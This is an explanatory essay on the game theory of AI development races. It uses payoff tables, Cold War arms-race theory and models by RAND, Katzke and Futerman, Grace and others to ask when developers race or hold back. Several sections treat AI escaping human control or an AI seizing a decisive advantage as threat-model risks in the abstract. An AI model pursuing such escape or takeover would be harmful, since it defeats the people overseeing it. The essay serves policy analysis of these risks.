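# The game theory of AI competition and why it needs careful game theorists

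## The game theory needed to follow the argument

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence give much the same reason for not slowing down, which is that someone less careful would win if they did. They are describing an AI race, a competition in which developers gain from reaching more capable AI before their rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It wrote that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not yet happened. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reads the passage as describing a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all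 the leading developers do.

Politicians in Washington cast China as the less careful party. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and on the same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that hasty regulation by Congress would lose the race to China (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Two days later Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Senators of both parties have talked this way too, including the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, both quoted in a critique in Lawfare. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejected the view that China will not slow down if America does, calling it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race*.

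The disagreement is about a game in the technical sense, so we can check it. The argument contains a forecast that the rival will press on if we stop, a ranking in which losing to that rival is worse than racing it, and an assumption that no agreement could hold both sides back. All of this might be true of two companies and false of two governments, or the other way round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms can slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

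### One small game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action, which in the simplest case is a single choice. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. In the table, two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

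| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is A's best response in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, and the same is true for B. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the only equilibrium here, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Textbooks call a game with this ranking of outcomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Defection* means racing when all would be better off if everyone held back.

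Suppose a developer that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because its speed raises the odds of a disaster that would ruin the winner as well. A's best response to a rival that holds back is now to hold back too, but its best response to a rival that races is still to race. Neither strategy is dominant any more, and the game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, allows for this case by letting the harm from winning exceed the benefits.

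Developers also compete more than once, since each new model starts another round. In *repeated play*, a player can punish a rival for what it did in earlier rounds. The harshest strategy of this kind is the *grim trigger*, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then never cooperate again. With the payoffs in the table, a developer facing a grim trigger can defect and get 4 once and 2 in every later round, or cooperate and get 3 in every round. Cooperating is better for the developer if it values the next round more than half as much as the present one and there is no known last round.

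*Incomplete information* means that a player doesn't know some fact about the game that another player knows, such as a rival's true payoffs or the strength of its unreleased models. The player must act on a guess, and the rival may have reason to encourage a wrong guess.

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because a party will later have reason to break its promise and nothing can hold it to the promise. This can happen even if both sides sincerely intend to keep the deal when they make it.

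### Who is playing

Four American companies lead as of late 2026. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The governments of the United States and China are also players, since they can subsidise, restrict or bind the companies in their countries.

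These players differ greatly. Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, against a little over $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years. American export controls on advanced chips widen the gap. Brookings adds that China is taking a different approach, which a simple race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) does not capture. If so, a symmetrical table like the one above misdescribes the contest, because the two sides have somewhat different goals.

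The United States and China also interpret each other's moves differently. In July 2026, Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. In September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who believed both camps in the American debate aimed to contain China. China can therefore see a proposal as hostile even when its American sponsors intend mutual restraint.

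Races between companies and races between states differ most in law and enforcement. Companies in one country share a legal system, which can both hinder and help a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls some forms of coordination among companies "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. But the same government can impose a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competing developer, and penalise whoever breaks it. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for such legislation. No such authority exists above the US and Chinese governments, and Johnson rejected creating one when he dismissed a transnational AI agency. Two governments that strike a deal have to police it themselves, so the deal depends on verification, meaning checks by outsiders or rivals that a developer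 is doing what it promised.

The number of players also affects whether a deal holds. Two governments can watch each other and know whom to blame if one breaks it. With four companies at the front and others close behind, a single defector can spoil a deal for the rest, and each new entrant is another party to persuade. The race between companies and the race between countries are also linked. An American law could settle matters among American companies without answering Johnson's objection, because the rival he has in mind is in another country.

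### The older study of arms races

Most of these ideas took shape during the Cold War, in work on nuclear rivals. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) deals with opponents who also share an interest. In a *zero-sum* conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses. A conflict between two nuclear powers is not zero-sum, because each wants to prevail but both want to avoid nuclear war. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling describes an experienced scholar of nuclear strategy and alliance politics who had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought of them as separable until he read the book and saw that they could be parts of one structure. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" likewise leaves out the common interest if there is a real chance of a disaster that strikes winner and loser together.

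Schelling's other main theme was commitment. A threat or promise influences an opponent only if the opponent believes it, so a player can gain by giving up the freedom to back out. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling's look back on the book, lists cases ranging from wars and strikes to price wars, blackmail and the disciplining of children.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that are content with the world as it is still arm against each other. He gave two reasons. The first is that no authority can make and enforce international law. The second is the *security dilemma*, which means that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that was bound to threaten any country with a coast or colonies, whatever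 the British intended.

How hard it is to cooperate depends on the payoffs. According to Jervis, cooperation is more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint, lose more from mutual hostility, have less to gain by exploiting a trusting rival, and expect each other to cooperate. He gives most weight to how much a state loses if it is exploited, which is the outcome with a payoff of 1 in the table. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island, was relaxed about upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, with strong powers all around it, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

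The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb also depended on how much the side that held back would lose before it could respond. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Today's argument about AI has the same structure and depends on the same factual question.

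The security dilemma also depends on technology. Jervis argued that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The same skill can be used to repair the software or break into it, and a rival cannot easily tell from outside which use comes first.

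James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that explanations of this type stop too early. War is costly to both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each state 0.1. A's expected payoff from war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war, and the width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs. The fact that nothing prevents states from fighting does not explain why they fail to agree on a division in that range.

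Fearon found two explanations for war that hold up. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, since a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Talking does not solve this, because each side knows the other has a reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, which he used to explain preventive war. He allowed that issues that cannot be divided could be a third explanation, but found it less persuasive because states can usually offer side payments or link one issue to another.

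Fearon was writing about war, and he accepted that the security dilemma may well foster arms races, so applying his argument to AI is only an analogy, though a useful one. The claim that "nobody can stop the others" leaves the same gap he complained of. If racing endangers everyone in the race, there should be a slower path that all of them prefer, and anyone who says it is out of reach should explain what blocks it. The explanation matters for policy because inspections can help when the obstacle is hidden information, while the risk of broken promises calls for penalties or a common rule. The analogy is weaker when the players don't believe in the danger. Trump called the warnings about AI exaggerated, and in Fearon's model a side that expects no harm narrows the range of possible deals.

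### Naive and non-naive analysis

A footnote in Jervis gives an example of bad strategic reasoning. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He favoured building because, if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money but its position would otherwise be unchanged. He never mentioned the outcome in which neither built. Including it might not have changed his advice, since Britain could still have gained something by building while Russia did not, but it would have shown that the two empires had something to negotiate about.

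*Naive analysis* of AI competition makes this kind of mistake by applying a textbook game without checking the payoffs, what the players know, the timing of their moves or the commitments open to them. For example, a July 2026 Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" on the grounds that everyone may be safer if all slow down together and that a lab or country slowing down alone risks defeat. Both statements may be right, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that a lab do better by racing while the others hold back than by holding back with them. A shared disaster could change the payoff from racing. Martin is more careful and says only that the companies seem to *view* their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

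*Non-naive analysis* derives the game from stated facts and shows which conclusions change when those facts change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two firms choose how fast to develop, and once the leader's capabilities outpace safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns: racing, and pacing, in which firms hold capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, either can occur. Readers can challenge every step of such a derivation, including its assumptions about the players. The model has two firms, and in the basic version each sees exactly how far the other has progressed, but the real contest includes at least four American companies, with Chinese developers a few months behind them.

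## Which game AI developers are playing

Axios called the competition a prisoner's dilemma, which implies that each player ranks four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: racing alone, holding back together, racing together, and holding back while the rival races. Fairly small changes in the assumed danger, or in how bad it is to lose, can change that ranking and make it a different game.

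### One set of payoffs, four games

Suppose two developers are in the same position, and each can either race or show restraint. Building advanced AI first, and safely, is worth 1 to a developer. If the rival does so instead, the outcome is worth *v*, which is near 0 if the winner dominates the loser and near 1 if the winner shares the benefits. A disaster is worth 0 to both. Mutual restraint is worth 0.7 to each, less than a safe win because it gives up or delays part of the prize. The probability of disaster is *q* if one developer races and *p* if both do.

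A developer that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is 1 − *q*, and that of the rival that held back is (1 − *q*)*v*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)(1 + *v*)/2. The table covers four cases with invented numbers.

| *v* | *q* | *p* | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Game |
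|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.30 | Restraint dominant |

The first row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is dominant because it gives a developer more whether the other shows restraint (0.90 against 0.70) or races (0.36 against 0.18). But when both race, each gets about half of what mutual restraint would have given them.

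The *stag hunt* takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Each developer's best response is to copy its rival, and both prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back. The earlier game in which racing alone yielded only 2.5 was a stag hunt. Some writers call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think it fits the contest between the United States and China better than a race does. For them, part of the benefit of cooperating is avoiding shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

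In *chicken*, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves, each developer's best response is to do the opposite of what its rival does. There are two equilibria in which one developer races and the other gives way. Each developer would prefer to be the one that races, but if both race in the hope that the other will give way, both get their worst outcome.

*Restraint is dominant* when holding back is better for each developer, whatever its rival does. Each developer then only has to understand its own payoffs, and doesn't need a treaty or trust in its rival.

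Two comparisons determine which game developers are playing. Against a rival that holds back, racing is better than holding back only if 1 − *q* is more than 0.7, which means the danger from a lone racer must be below 30%. Against a rival that races, racing is better only if a share in the joint race is worth more than being left behind, which depends on *v* and on how much danger the second racer adds. People who call the game a prisoner's dilemma assume that racing is better in both cases, usually without giving figures for either.

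A fifth possibility, which game theorists call *deadlock*, arises for people who think the danger is slight. With *v* at 0.6, *q* at 0.02 and *p* at 0.05, a joint race yields 0.76, more than mutual restraint. Both sides prefer the race, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

### The RAND model and the second racer

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply it to two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries choose simultaneously, and exactly one achieves AGI first.

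*F* is the value of being first, and *S* is the value of being second. Countries that move at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers.

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*), but accelerating also brings on the shared cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if *c* is larger, though the report's title describes only one of these results. For example, with *F* at 10, *S* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a stag hunt when *c* is 3.

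If the rival accelerates, both countries will bear *c* anyway, so the other country loses nothing by accelerating too and raises its chance of being first from *x* back to one half. Racing is therefore always the best response to racing in this model, which rules out both chicken and dominant restraint. Abraham and colleagues say in their appendix that chicken would require unrealistic assumptions, such as the slower country being more likely to come first.

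Chicken arises more easily from a point in the paper's own list of limitations, that two accelerating countries may create more risk than one. Suppose the gain is still 2, but the shared cost is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. Each country then does better by accelerating against a cautious rival (a gain of 2 for a cost of 1) but not against a fast one (a gain of 2 for an extra cost of 3), so the game is chicken. With costs of 3 and 6, restraint is dominant. Which game applies depends on whether a second racer makes a disaster more likely or only changes who causes it, a question about AI development that game theory can't settle.

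The simple version does give governments a clear test. If Washington and Beijing both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, Abraham and colleagues expect both to put speed ahead of safety. Restraint becomes possible if both come to judge that the risks are larger and each can verify what the other is doing. The test assumes that the two governments see the same risks, a limitation the RAND researchers also list.

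### How much the fear of losing explains

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought a safety treaty was fanciful, because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could leave them behind for good. In a tight race, he wrote, any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable", since either side could abandon it and race ahead.

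Another advocate of racing, Hunter Ash, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear arsenal without using it, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. But he says that, in the view of those who fear AI, building it is the same as "firing" it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%.

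An August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes both men and answers them with a short calculation. Measure everything from the situation in which nobody builds superintelligence, and suppose that doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good. Building alone then pays only if the probability of doom is below 1/(1 + *k*). Ash's figure of 50% is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt. (In the worked example above, winning adds 0.3 to the value of restraint and disaster takes away 0.7, which is where the 30% came from.)

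That formula does not include the payoff from losing. A country that fears Chinese or American domination has a reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but that fear alone gives it no reason to race if the rival is holding back. So Aschenbrenner's premise that losing would be a catastrophe does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of domination does make cooperation harder to achieve in a stag hunt, and this is the best argument for his conclusion. In the stag hunt in the table, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 55% confident that the rival will too. That threshold rises to 67% if losing is as bad as disaster (*v* = 0) and falls to 29% if losing is fairly tolerable (*v* = 0.4). Someone who fears domination can therefore want mutual restraint, know that the rival wants it too, and still sensibly race on a moderate suspicion that the rival will cheat.

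The essay's author thinks the leaders of AI companies are already above the threshold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind give no number but say it is more than zero. Whether these estimates exceed the threshold depends on *k*, which nobody can measure. One reader commented that a leader who expects AI to bring an almost unlimited lifespan may value winning about as much as he fears doom, which would push the threshold back up towards 50%.

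Another weakness is the assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds. That is true by definition in a game with two players, but real developers have other rivals close behind. Suppose mutual restraint between the leaders is worth 0.55 instead of 0.7, because someone outside the deal may catch up and race. In the stag hunt row, racing alone is worth 0.60, so the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma even though AI is no more dangerous than before. Those who favour a two-party deal therefore need to explain what happens with developers outside it.

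### The danger in a decisive advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the racing argument but try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. From these premises they derive three dangers.

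One is war, because a superintelligence that could defeat any army could also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The rival would hold back only if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win the race itself. In the last case, the race is close and nobody can count on winning.

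Loss of control is another danger. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities leap ahead, since rivals could keep pace with slow progress or intervene in time. But a leap would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. The remaining danger is domestic, because a few people who control a system that can overpower foreign militaries could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might not save American democracy.

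Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who can't easily drop the premise that AI would give a decisive advantage. It doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, though such a person has less reason to race.

The argument also doesn't establish how much each of the three dangers raises *q*, the risk from racing alone. This matters because the game changes only when *q* passes a threshold, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They do describe a case in which a state that understands the danger races anyway. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it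 regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A state that cares only about its survival will choose the 10% risk over the 20% risk. Better verification would help if it cut that 20% to less than 10%.

They are more optimistic about verification than their model allows. They say that a state needs less confidence in the other's compliance as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In the stag hunt row, that gap is 0.46 and the required confidence is 55%. If *q* falls from 0.4 to 0.31, the gap is still 0.46, but the payoff from racing alone is now 0.69, almost as high as the payoff from mutual restraint, and the required confidence jumps to 91%. However bad a joint race would be, a deal is robust only if racing alone is clearly worse than keeping the deal.

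Two articles in the online journal Just Security reached a similar position in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Restraint isn't rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so they must think the payoffs are different or that something else holds the states to the deal. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Such checks suit a stag hunt, whereas neither state would need them if restraint were dominant.

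### Leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a leading state and a lagging one, unlike the games so far, whose players were equals. Its authors include philosophers at KU Leuven and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk that its AI escapes control, or pauses, which slows it down but makes its AI completely safe. A state that pauses may still get lucky and finish first. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured in units of a safe win, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

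The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on *C* and the size of the lead. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both pause or both race. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much the game depends on the lead. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires (*σ* = 0.1 in the paper's notation), two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 1.6, and each will pause whatever the other does once *C* reaches about 8.9. If the leader instead has an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, the laggard will join a mutual pause only if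 *C* is at least 3.6. When *C* is 2, the evenly matched states are in Trust and the unequal ones are in Subversion.

Aschenbrenner thinks a tight race makes a treaty unstable, and the moratorium paper describes states as most tempted to sprint when they are neck and neck. But Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense for both sides the closer the contest is. The moratorium paper's own formulas support Lawfare's view. A state that is behind gives up its best hope by agreeing to a pause, while an equal gives up much less. American export controls that hold China back could therefore make it less willing to accept a pause.

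Two other changes make a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win instead of nothing, the *C* that evenly matched states need in order to pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built has nearly the same effect, because a state that isn't sure a sprint will work has less reason to try one.

The paper is meant to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, and some of its assumptions favour that result. It assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely, which no real pause would do. The 15% is the paper's own estimate, drawn from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But Subversion is an uncomfortable finding for supporters of a moratorium, because in it a less scrupulous rival overtakes a responsible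 leader, which is what American opponents of a pause say they fear.

### When racing is the losing move

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work, questioned the arms race story before most of these models existed. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she started with an arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and whoever has more takes 10 from the other side. Each side does better by building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. She then added a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both sides own. If the rival doesn't build, building now yields −1 on average and abstaining yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10. Each side now does better by building only if the other builds, which makes the game a stag hunt.

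With her numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build. She acknowledges that she invented the payoffs, so the percentages are not evidence of where the real thresholds are. Her point was that nobody had established which range we are in.

In another of her models, your best choice is to put all your effort into safety, which is more surprising because the danger is small. AI that doesn't share human goals has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival puts all its effort into speed, so putting all of yours into safety lowers your chance of coming first from 50% to zero. But half of your safety work also protects the rival's system, making it safe enough that losing to it is better for you than winning with an unsafe AI of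 your own.

All of this depends on the rival using your safety work. Some of Grace's friends objected that the rival might not use it, and that its values might be worse than yours, so even a small chance of winning could be worth the danger. She didn't claim to have refuted them. She concluded that the right speed depends heavily on many numbers, even within their plausible ranges, and that intuition about races is a poor guide to it.

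She made the case to a wider public in Time in 2023. She wrote that one of the parties can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be advanced AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by treading carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might be about to sprint and that he himself could sprint more safely than Bob.

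The race between AI companies fits a prisoner's dilemma and the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt equally well. The companies have a great deal of money and information, but they could also be racing because they are wrong about the risk. Grace offers another explanation. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. Winning is worth more to them relative to disaster, so the same technology can put them in a prisoner's dilemma while the public would be better off if everybody slowed down.

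### Players who disagree about the danger

Nearly all of these models give both players the same estimate of the risk, but real players act on their own beliefs, which differ. Trump, for example, dismisses warnings that Amodei takes seriously. The Chinese leader Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though outsiders can't easily tell how much weight he gives it.

A single sceptic can be enough to start a race. Suppose one developer, the sceptic, holds the beliefs in the first row of the table (*q* = 0.1, *p* = 0.4) and the other, the worrier, holds those in the second (*q* = 0.4, *p* = 0.6). Both set *v* at 0.2. The sceptic races whatever the worrier does. The worrier knows this and races too, since it expects 0.24 from racing and 0.12 from being left behind. Both would have preferred mutual restraint, which each values at 0.70. Reassuring the sceptic about the worrier's intentions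 would change nothing, because the sceptic would race even against a rival it trusted completely. The sceptic would hold back only if it faced a penalty for racing or came to believe that *q* is above 0.3. In the second case, the two would still have to learn to trust each other.

The same disagreement ends differently if losing is less terrible. When *v* is 0.5 and the sceptic holds the beliefs in the third row and the worrier those in the fourth, the worrier holds back whatever the sceptic does, and the sceptic races alone. The worrier can't usefully threaten to race in return, because it believes racing would leave it even worse off. A sceptic in deadlock is even harder to deal with, because it would reject mutual restraint even if someone could guarantee it.

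The moratorium paper handles disagreement by arguing that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November; and the government safety institutes founded since. These show growing concern among experts and officials, but the model depends on how concerned the decision-maker is. Elections can change who that is, and the paper concedes that a party trying to hold on to power may act against its country's long-term interest.

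Persuasion is also difficult because a worried developer gains if its rival slows down, which gives the rival a reason to doubt its warnings. Some Chinese experts already question whether such warnings are sincere, suspecting a plan to contain China. A rival doesn't have to trust the developer if it can check the evidence itself, for example by reproducing a dangerous behaviour in its own models.

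## Why competition pushes developers to trade safety for speed

The games above gave developers only two choices, to race or to hold back. Most real decisions are smaller, such as whether to run another month of tests, or how many chips to move from safety research to training the next model. Contest models cover these smaller choices. In a *contest*, players compete for a prize, and each can improve its chance of winning by giving up something, in this case safety. We can use these models to explain why a developer that would rather be careful still cuts corners, and to ask how much safer the race would be if one source of pressure disappeared.

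### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, and the losing teams' precautions do nothing to reduce that risk.

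A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it minds losing to that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. (The *v* of the earlier games is 1 − *e*.)

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the follower can win only by picking a level below *s* − 0.4, for a payoff of just under *s* − 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s* and a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − 0.4, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.4/*e*. At a higher level, the leader would lose the race, and at a lower one, it would add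 danger for no gain. So it picks 0.4/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

The leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%.

The follower never wins this race, but the possibility that it might cut corners determines how safe the leader can be and still win. This partly supports the argument that a careful developer should get ahead and stay ahead. But the leader in this model has the same preferences as the follower and would be just as reckless with a smaller lead.

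In the moratorium paper, a large lead makes a pause harder to agree on. Both results can hold, because the leader here is safer even without an agreement.

Extra teams reduce safety because they narrow the gap between the best team and the next. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% risk of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to 42% and 67%, so when there are five teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk about as much as removing three teams.

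However, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

### Short races and long ones

Those teams choose once, so none of them can punish a rival for cutting corners. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. It uses *evolutionary game theory*, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, rather than assuming that players calculate their best move.

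In each round, two teams share the profits from the products they have built so far, and the faster team gets more. Safe development costs money and takes longer. The team that completes the last round first wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that develops unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out its gains, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are *conditionally safe*, meaning they start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

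Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones in a short race, where the prize is worth far more than the profits along the way. Two unsafe teams then split the same prize as two safe teams, but earn it at 1.5 times the rate. If their risk of disaster is below 33%, the extra speed outweighs it, and both do better than if both were safe. Above 33%, both would be better off safe.

But the unsafe strategy stops spreading only when the risk of disaster passes 78%, not 33%. Two teams with the same strategy each get half the prize, while an unsafe team facing a safe one gets all of it. Added across both kinds of opponent, an unsafe team gets three times as much as a safe team, and gets it 1.5 times as fast, so it has a 4.5-fold advantage before counting disasters. At a risk of 75%, in a race of 100 rounds, an average of 81% of the population follows the always-unsafe strategy, although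 everyone would gain if all were safe.

Conditional safety, where a team takes precautions only as long as its rival does, doesn't help in a short race. The team finds out after one round that its rival is skipping precautions and starts skipping them too, but it never catches up.

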